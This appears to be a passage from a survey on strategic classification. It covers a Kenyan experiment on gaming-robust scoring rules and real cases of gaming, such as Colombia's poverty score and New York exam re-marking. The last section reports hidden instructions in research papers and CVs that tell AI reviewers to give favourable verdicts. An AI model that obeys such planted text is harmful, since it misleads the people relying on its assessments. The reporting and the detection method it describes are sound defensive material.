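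Every complex challenge used a linear rule. With one feature, the payment is α + β*x*, where *x* is, say, the number of texts sent that week. Someone who would naturally send *x*₀ texts can send more or fewer, at a cost of

½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)²

The first extra text costs almost nothing and each further one costs more, so people add texts until the next one costs as much as it pays. Their best response is

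*x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*

Researchers can therefore measure *c* with a simple challenge. If a reward of one cent per text leads people to send 25 more texts a week, *c* is 1/25, or 0.04.

People also differ in gaming ability, γ, which changes the best response to *x*₀ + βγ/*c*. Frankel and Kartik's model has the same form, with 1/*c* in place of *m*. Putting this response into the rule gives a payment of

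α + β*x*₀ + β²γ/*c*

As in their model, the last term adds noise because γ varies. This noise is proportional to β²/*c*, so halving the weight on a behaviour cuts the noise to a quarter, and a behaviour that is ten times as costly to change adds a tenth as much.

The researchers built a strategy-robust rule in four steps:

1. They took each person's average behaviour in control weeks as that person's natural behaviour.
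2. They estimated the cost of changing each behaviour, and how much gaming ability varied, from the responses to random rewards.
3. For any candidate rule, they calculated how each person would respond, drawing the unexplained part of gaming ability at random.
4. They chose the rule with the lowest squared error after those responses.

The baseline was LASSO, a standard method that fits a linear rule while penalising large weights, so that weak features drop out. Using it means assuming that people will keep behaving as they did in control weeks. The researchers limited both kinds of rule to three features so participants could read them on a small screen.

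Rewarding one behaviour can also change another. For each cent that people earned per missed incoming call, they sent about four more texts a week, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But the data were too noisy to measure most of these effects, so the researchers set them all to zero in the model.

### What was cheap to fake

The table shows some of the measured costs. The last column, 1/*c*, is the change that a reward of one cent per unit would produce in a week.

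| Behaviour | Cost, *c* | Change for one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls made that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Texts received on the busiest day | 3.47 | 0.3 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were far easier to change than calls, and people found it harder to get calls than to make them. Features that summarise a pattern, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were also harder to change than simple counts.

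The highest estimated costs include 19,761 for adding a second to the average length of one's evening calls and 184 billion for spending more time near the study's office. These numbers are not directly comparable with the cost of a text because the units differ. The estimation method also pushes costs upwards when there is little sign of a response, so the largest values probably mean only that the rewards had no clear effect.

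The cost estimates for individual behaviours are imprecise, even for the easy ones. A direct comparison of weeks gave an estimated response of 24.5 texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16. Taken together, though, the responses were much too large to be due to chance.

The data reasonably supported the model's two main assumptions. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, although people reacted less to deductions than to payments. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more from person to person, as expected if each person's cost is *c*/γ. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained little of this difference, as people who rated their skills as advanced had an advantage of only about 9%.

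Some of the most useful features were easy to change. For example, average battery level was one of the better predictors of income or intelligence, and anyone can raise it by keeping their phone plugged in.

### Secret and disclosed rules

In the final weeks, from November 2019 to January 2020, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard or a robust rule and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. Participants always knew what the app was meant to predict and how much they could earn. When the rule was disclosed, they also saw the formula in words and had a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls or texts.

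The two rules for guessing income were, in cents:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base payment | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters.

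People who didn't know the rule tended to guess wrong. Across all the complex challenges, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour under secrecy went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% under disclosure. Most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but under secrecy 21.1% of all changes were clearly in the wrong direction and 14.0% were clearly in the right one. The simulated borrowers of Ghalme and colleagues, who inferred a secret rule by training a classifier on the decisions other people received, were probably much better informed than real borrowers would be.

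The next table shows the realised errors, averaged over eight outcomes that included income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill. The error is the typical gap between what the rule paid a person and what it should have paid, given that person's true characteristics. (It is a root mean squared error, so large gaps count more heavily.)

| | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
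| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants knew the rules, robust rules had an 11% lower error than standard ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The error for each type of rule is based on about 1,250 to 1,300 person-weeks. For income alone, the errors when participants knew the rules were $3.68 and $3.48, but with fewer than 100 person-weeks for each rule, that gap could easily be chance.

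Disclosure raised the error of standard rules by 23%. Disclosed robust rules had 9.3% more error than secret standard rules, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This is the relevant comparison for a lender that now relies on secrecy and is considering publishing a better rule. Disclosure raised the error of robust rules by about 11% relative to the same rules kept secret.

These figures have changed between versions. In the July 2023 draft of the researchers' earlier paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 17% and of robust rules by 6%. The realised errors in the 2025 manuscript are unchanged in the online appendix to the published paper (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026), dated August 2026. Both estimates of the loss from disclosure are now higher, but robust rules still lose less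 than half as much as standard ones.

A check in the appendix raises more doubt about the 23%. Some participants had earlier received rewards for the same behaviours that appeared in the complex rule they later faced, so the researchers had partly measured costs on the people they tested. Without these participants, the errors under disclosed rules barely change, at $4.68 for standard rules and $4.11 for robust ones, but the errors under secret rules rise to $5.12 and $4.41. In this smaller group, standard rules did worse when secret than when disclosed. Disclosure probably didn't help, because the secret figure for standard rules is very noisy, with a standard error of $0.45. The evidence that robust rules do better under disclosure is stronger than the evidence on how much disclosure increases error.

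### Predicted and realised errors

A principal could have used the measured costs to predict the results of the complex challenges before seeing them. Under disclosure, the predicted error in the appendix was $7.81 for standard rules and $4.03 for robust ones. The realised errors were $4.64 and $4.13, so the prediction was far too high for standard rules but close for robust ones. Anyone who relied on the predictions alone would have expected robust rules to nearly halve the error, when they reduced it by about a ninth.

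The model was better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. For disclosed rules, its predicted ranking was closer to the actual one than a ranking that assumed nobody would change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and suggest that a principal may not need to know costs precisely.

They also found that the ranking depended on allowing for unexplained differences in gaming ability. With those differences set to zero, the model still predicted that people would respond to rewards, but it ranked disclosed rules no more accurately than assuming nobody would respond. Setting them too high also made the ranking worse. This is good evidence for Frankel and Kartik's argument that unequal ability makes data less informative more than the average response does. But the researchers had no firm basis for choosing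 the setting in advance. They began with a value large enough to make the robust rules differ noticeably from the standard ones, checked it against early results, and kept it in all but one week.

The rules used in the field also came from preliminary cost estimates, and most contained a small error in how the researchers had calculated gaming ability. According to the final model, the median robust rule still achieved 90% of the possible improvement.

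### Small stakes and weak predictions

The stakes were smaller than the promise of up to 1,000 shillings suggests. Under the standard income rule, the measured costs of changing behavior imply that a typical participant would send 11 fewer texts, make one more call and receive two more texts. This would raise the payment by about 5 cents, on an average payment of $3.34, and the effort would cancel half of the gain. Some of the other outcomes must have offered stronger incentives, because the predicted error for standard rules was so high, but nobody's ability to pay the rent depended on any of the rules.

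Larger stakes would presumably lead to more gaming. In the model, people who value a decision ten times as much change their behaviour ten times as much. The experiment can't confirm that this pattern holds so far beyond the rewards it tested. Some changes in behaviour also have a limit, since people who already send no texts can't send fewer.

Phone use was also a weak predictor in this sample. Ten behaviours together explained about 3% of the differences in income and about the same share for intelligence. For intelligence, the correct payment was 1,000 shillings for people who scored above the median on a test and nothing for everyone else. Paying everyone 500 shillings would give an error of $5.00. The predicted error without gaming was $4.97 for both the standard and the robust rule, so neither was much better than paying everyone the same amount. The researchers attribute the weak predictions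 to a small, fairly uniform sample that they observed for a short time. A lender with a more accurate rule would have more to lose both from gaming and from putting less weight on its data.

The choice of outcomes could exaggerate the benefit of robust rules. The researchers preferred outcomes for which the standard and robust rules differed enough to compare. That makes sense in a test of the method, but they point out that these outcomes are likely to be more sensitive to gaming than randomly chosen ones.

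Each challenge lasted only a week, so participants had little time to experiment or learn tricks from one another, and the principal never refitted a rule to the behaviour that rule had caused. The researchers could only simulate such retraining, using the costs they had measured. In the simulation, standard rules performed nearly as well as the robust ones after about four rounds, then got worse. The standard rules for intelligence eventually performed worse than they had before any retraining.

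With only three features, participants could see exactly which changes were rewarded. A real score may use hundreds of features, which makes it harder to explain and possibly harder to game. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about disclosing a complex model, whose users might receive only a rough explanation.

### Cheaper ways to learn the costs

Few principals can spend months paying people to send texts, so Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a survey could replace the experiment. They asked 158 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 13 experts to predict how Kenyan phone owners would respond to rewards. In one question, they told respondents that a typical person sends 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if paid 2 cents for each. Accurate answers earned a bonus.

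The costs implied by the survey answers correlated with the measured costs at 0.30. Respondents greatly underestimated how much costs differ between behaviours. Among seven behaviours that appeared in the income and intelligence rules, the highest measured cost was about 100 times the lowest, but the highest survey cost was only about 1.5 times the lowest. Several respondents did see how people might exploit the rewards. One wrote that if calls paid by the second, they would ring a friend and leave the line open all day.

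Even these poor estimates could be useful. The researchers built rules from the survey costs and used the measured costs to predict how the rules would perform under disclosure. They compared these rules with ones that LASSO produced using only the half of behaviours hardest to change, which resembles the common practice of leaving out anything easy to fake. All the errors in the table are predictions, since the researchers didn't test the survey-based or restricted rules on participants.

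| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Hard-to-change behaviours only | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Robust, with survey costs | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Robust, with measured costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, using cost estimates from a survey delivered about four fifths of the predicted gain from using measured costs, and leaving out the behaviours that were easier to fake delivered nearly all of it. For intelligence, neither method helped, though there was very little to gain. A designer with a rough idea of which features are easy to fake may get much of the benefit without an experiment. In this comparison, however, the choice of which behaviours to leave out relied on the measured costs.

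### Misreading a disclosed rule

The Kenyan participants had a calculator that showed what each behaviour paid. Without such help, people may misjudge a rule even when they have seen it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misperceive the weights on features and reports a study of how people respond to an AI system that explains its weights.

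Suppose a college weights school grades at 70% and an entrance test at 30%, and admits everyone with a combined score of at least 60. Applicants think the weights are 55% and 45%. One formula in the paper, borrowed from research on how people misjudge probabilities, produces about this much distortion at a fairly strong setting. Applicants can raise either mark, and the effort required is the sum of the squared changes. The table shows four applicants who could all manage the effort needed to reach 60 if they read the rule correctly.

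| Grades | Test | Real score | Perceived score | Real score after responding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 57.5 | 61.3 | 57.5 | Reject |
| 50 | 60 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | Reject |
| 60 | 50 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 61.6 | Accept |
| 70 | 40 | 61.0 | 56.5 | 64.6 | Accept |

The first applicant does nothing, believing that 61.3 is enough. The second works towards 60 but puts too much effort into the test and falls short. The third gets in with about 2.6 times the necessary effort, and the fourth didn't need to do anything. Applicants who are stronger in the less important subject overrate their chances, and those who are stronger in the more important one underrate them. Some others would give up because they wrongly think the cut-off is out of reach, or put in all the effort they can when they have no way of reaching it.

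Misreading a fixed rule can only reduce the number of people who get in, because anyone who succeeds despite misreading it could have made the same changes after reading it correctly. This helps the principal only if those who miss out are mostly unqualified. In the running example, mistakes that leave people short of the cut-off help a principal who uses 5 and hurt one who uses 7, as wrong guesses about a secret rule do. Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly show that a firm can do worse with biased applicants than with rational ones when many of those who stop short are qualified.

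In one study, participants had a limited budget for improving features, and each further improvement to the same feature cost more. The best plan was therefore to spread the budget across features, putting more into those with more weight. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. This bias was stronger when the system used more features or gave them very unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some people put a disproportionate share of the budget into whichever feature started lower.

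That last habit suggests that misperceived weights are only part of the explanation. People who understand the weights but like to divide a budget evenly, or to improve their weakest feature, would also put too little into the most important one. A principal who wants to help applicants could correct a misperception by displaying the weights more clearly, but people who follow a rule of thumb might need a direct recommendation or a calculator like the one in Nairobi.

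### Reports that decide who gets a grant

All of these participants changed their own features. Hussam, Rigol and Roth instead found evidence of misreporting in a field experiment in India, where people ranked their peers. According to a summary by Björkegren and colleagues, people skewed their reports in favour of friends and family when they believed the reports would help decide who received grants. The researchers also explored ways to reduce this favouritism.

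These participants lied to help other people. A rule that only prevents people from improving their own ranking would not stop this. If friends can agree to favour one another, the principal needs protection against coalitions as well as individuals.

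## Gaming observed in deployed systems

Researchers can choose the rules in an experiment and compare people who face different ones, but to study deployed systems they have to rely on existing records, such as poverty scores, exam marks or pollution readings.

One sign of gaming is a cluster of scores on the favourable side of a cut-off and a gap on the other side, as in the running example with a cut-off of 5. Real scores aren't spread evenly, so researchers may fit a smooth curve to the scores further from the cut-off and use it to estimate how many people would score near the cut-off without gaming. The shortfall below the cut-off, or the excess just above it, is then roughly the number of people who moved.

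A sudden change in the numbers when officials learn a formula, or when a machine replaces the people who recorded a reading, can also reveal gaming. Researchers can compare the suspect numbers with a similar measure that nobody had a reason to manipulate. The results of each method can have innocent explanations, such as a recession in the year the formula came out, so the most convincing studies combine methods.

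Most of the well-measured cases of gaming involve simple rules and no machine learning, and in several, the people who gamed the rules were not the ones being scored.

| Case | Who acted | What they did | What the decision used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian poverty score | Mostly local officials | Entered false answers | Fixed weights and a cut-off |
| New York school exams | Teachers | Added marks to near-misses | A fixed pass mark |
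| US heart surgery ratings | Surgeons and hospitals | Chose healthier patients | Death rates adjusted for risk |
| Chinese air quality | Local officials | Reported low readings | The reported readings |
| Zara's shipments | Store managers | Asked for too much stock | A learned forecast |
| Digital credit | Borrowers | Changed their behaviour | A learned credit score |

The first two cases and the Chinese one involve false reports. The surgeons' records could all be true, and so could the borrowers'.

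### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s, Colombia introduced a national system called SISBEN to decide who should receive social benefits. Municipal staff went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling, income and household members. The municipalities processed the answers themselves, using a computer program from the central government that calculated a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits.

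*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of Colombia's population, whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal administrators the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just under the eligibility cutoff of 47 than just over it. The table shows how much the percentage of people at each score drops at the cutoff, in percentage points.

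| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.55 |

The drops up to 1997 could easily be chance, but the later ones could not.

Camacho and Conover then looked for explanations other than gaming. They checked the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula doesn't naturally produce more scores just below 47. Colombia's 1999 recession should also have affected other data, so they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which weren't used to decide anyone's benefits. None of the surveys showed a drop in the number of scores at 47. Municipalities also hadn't simply moved on to poorer areas over time.

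Some of the manipulation was crude. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. Their records showed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people in groups with suspiciously similar answers. They flagged the places and months with the highest share of repeated answers, so the total may include honest families who happened to be alike. But 97% of the people flagged scored below the eligibility cutoff, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

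This evidence points to officials more than to families, because no family could arrange for thousands of strangers to have the same answers. A family might hide a television, and there were stories of people borrowing children for the interview. In most cases the recorded score matched what the formula gives for the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the score.

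Local politicians had a reason to do this, because benefits can win votes. In the six months before an election, the excess of scores just below the line was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been closer. When competitiveness was one standard deviation higher, the excess was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. That estimate uses only 132 observations, but Camacho and Conover found no such link in periods further from an election, which supports the political explanation. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the timing of the early interviews strategic and the later manipulation of scores corrupt.

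They estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, about a third as many as should have qualified according to the household surveys. The estimate is rough, but even half that number would be a serious failure in a country of 40 million.

The standard model fits this case badly because it assumes that larger changes are harder for agents to make. An official who invents answers can produce a score of 31 about as easily as one of 46. Lowering the threshold from 47 to 40, which corresponds to raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 in the running example, would have excluded poor families with honest answers, while officials would have invented lower scores. The government instead introduced a new questionnaire with a secret formula in 2003, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Even so, later research cited by Camacho and Conover found that individuals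 manipulated the new system.

### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

High school pupils in New York State have to pass exams called the Regents to graduate. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school usually marked the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied about 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. Scores clustered at and just above the two main pass marks, 55 and 65, with unusually few just below them.

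Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers pushed about 6% of all scores over a pass mark, including 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores. In English, where one extra mark on an essay typically adds four points to the final score, the cluster of scores extended a few points above the pass mark, as expected if teachers were adding single essay marks. City tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, had no such cluster.

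Two reforms then showed what had made the manipulation possible. After newspapers reported the pattern in early 2011, the state banned schools from re-marking exams that had just missed the pass mark. In 2012, some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the exams at central sites, and by June 2013 all schools in the city used central marking. The table shows the estimated share of near-miss exams whose scores teachers raised to 65.

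| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the re-marking ban | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, pilot schools marked centrally | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, all schools marked centrally | About 0% | About 0% |

Pressure on schools to raise their results does not appear to explain why teachers inflated scores. Teachers raised about 60% of near-misses in 2001 and 2002, before the main accountability systems took effect, and 42% afterwards. In a randomised trial of bonuses linked partly to exam results, schools in the bonus scheme manipulated scores slightly less than the others. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. A designer who assumed that teachers cared about money and removed the bonuses would not have reduced the manipulation.

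This help had mixed effects. Raising a pupil's score increased their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced their chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10. The reduction probably occurred because pupils who failed had to study the basic material again, and some learned it much better the second time.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

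Surgeons can improve their published ratings without falsifying anything. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and it added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing ratings for both in November 1992. The ratings accounted for how ill patients were, but doctors can see warning signs that a database doesn't record. A surgeon could therefore get a better rating by operating more skilfully or by turning away patients who looked likely to die.

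In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used 1987–1994 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They measured how ill patients had been by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission. They used heart attack patients as a comparison because surgeons can usually decline to perform a bypass but have no say in who has a heart attack.

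| Change in average earlier hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |

The pool of bypass patients became healthier in the two states with ratings, while heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere. After allowing for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that bypass patients' earlier hospital use fell by about 4% to 5%. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that the ratings had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

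The effects depended on how ill patients were. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly less heart failure. The estimated effect on deaths among the sicker patients was statistically significant under only one of two assumptions about when the New York ratings began to matter.

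An agency that judged the ratings by the death rates it published, which covered only bypass patients, would have reached the opposite conclusion and counted the ratings as a success. Bypass patients' death rate in the year after surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, which Dranove and colleagues attribute to surgeons choosing healthier patients.

The ratings did have a benefit, as more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. The study covers only the first few years, so it can't rule out later improvements in surgery. But it shows a harm that the social burden leaves out, since that measure counts only the costs to agents. Here, the agents were surgeons and hospitals, and much of the harm fell on their patients.

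### Pollution readings before and after automation

China's central government relied on local officials to report air pollution, although it had reason to judge them by the results. It then began to automate the monitoring. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from just before and after each switch to automation. The data covered 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study.

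Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately after cities automated their pollution monitoring, and stayed higher. Changing the monitoring system doesn't make the air dirtier, so the earlier reports were probably much too low. The American Economic Association reports estimated increases in more than 70% of cities, although the increase was statistically significant on its own in only 33 cities.

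A jump like this is strong evidence of under-reporting, but it doesn't by itself show how much was deliberate, because older equipment might also give lower readings. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that the low figures, deliberate or not, had led residents to think the air was cleaner than it was and take too few precautions.

### False requests and learned scores

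The fashion chain Zara is closer to the models of misreporting, because its demand forecast is based partly on store managers' requests. Researchers suspected managers of inflating those requests, but under an older process in which warehouse staff decided shipments by hand. There is no published estimate of how much managers exaggerated, so Zara is better evidence that managers have a reason to misreport than of how much damage misreporting did.

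A forecasting model could learn to scale down requests if every manager always asked for a fifth too much, but if managers exaggerate most when a popular item is running short, the same request can mean different things in different weeks. Sales records don't fully show demand either, because a shop that sells out on Tuesday has no record of what it could have sold on Friday. Dekel and colleagues quote the Zara researchers' suggestion that the company might reward managers for accurate forecasts.

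A forecast can be useful even when some of its inputs are unreliable. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* (2010) estimates from a controlled field experiment that the new distribution process, which serves 1,500 stores, raised sales by 3% to 4%.

Digital lenders have had more obvious trouble with gaming. Björkegren and colleagues report that borrowers learned which behaviours would raise their credit limits, and that several lenders restricted lending after experiencing manipulation. The paper cites news coverage of the problem but gives no figures for the losses, which lenders have little reason to publish.

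It is often hard to tell whether these borrowers are gaming or improving. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Someone who withdraws the money as soon as the loan arrives has gamed the score, but someone who keeps it there may have become more likely to repay.

Lenders usually respond by keeping the rule secret and retraining it when it stops working. Secrecy may help, since disclosure increased errors in the Kenyan experiment, but lenders who rely on retraining discover new tricks by making bad loans.

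### Costs and true labels

A principal who wants to build a strategy-robust classifier needs to know what it costs agents to change their features. In the running example, the principal could learn this from the records. The gap between 3 and 5 shows that people will add up to 2 points to get a place, so the right cut-off is 7. But this works only if everyone responds as the model assumes. Even then, the principal learns only the cost relative to the value of a place.

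The New York exams show how misleading such a calculation could be. Scores were missing mainly between 60 and 64. State guidelines required a second marking of maths and science exams in that range, which gave teachers an opportunity to raise scores and probably influenced marking in other subjects. The missing scores therefore don't show that five points was the most a teacher was willing to add. If the state had raised the pass mark to 70 and moved the re-marking range with it, teachers might have raised scores of 65 to 69 instead.

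Clusters also reveal only some of the gaming. The 45,000 Colombians with a score of 31 were far below the cut-off, so they added nothing to the jump at 47. A teacher who was slightly generous to everyone wouldn't create a cluster either, and Dee and colleagues point out that their method can't separate this bias from real differences in ability. So a smooth distribution doesn't prove that nobody is gaming, particularly if people can only guess where the cut-off is.

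The true label is often missing as well. Camacho and Conover could estimate how many people had their scores lowered, but not how many of them were poor in ways the questionnaire had missed. If many were, some of the cheating corrected the formula's mistakes, but if officials chose people for their political connections, the changes probably wasted money meant for the poor. Camacho and Conover leave open which of these happened, because finding out would have required someone to visit the families again and assess their needs independently.

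### Text written for automated readers

People now also tailor text to AI systems that screen job applications or review research. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers, by authors at 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. Software could read the instructions, but an ordinary reader would not see them. In October 2025, the staffing company ManpowerGroup told the New York Times that it was finding hidden text in roughly a tenth of the CVs it scanned with AI.

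Hidden instructions of this kind are pure gaming, because they take almost no effort and don't improve the paper or the applicant. The motive isn't always clear, though, and one of the researchers defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who break the rules by handing their work to an AI system. The figures count detected attempts, so they don't show how often the trick worked.

A screener can easily check for hidden text in a CV by comparing what the software reads with what appears on the page. An applicant who asks a chatbot to rewrite a CV around the wording of the job advert leaves no such evidence, and the employer can't tell from the CV alone whether the applicant suits the job.
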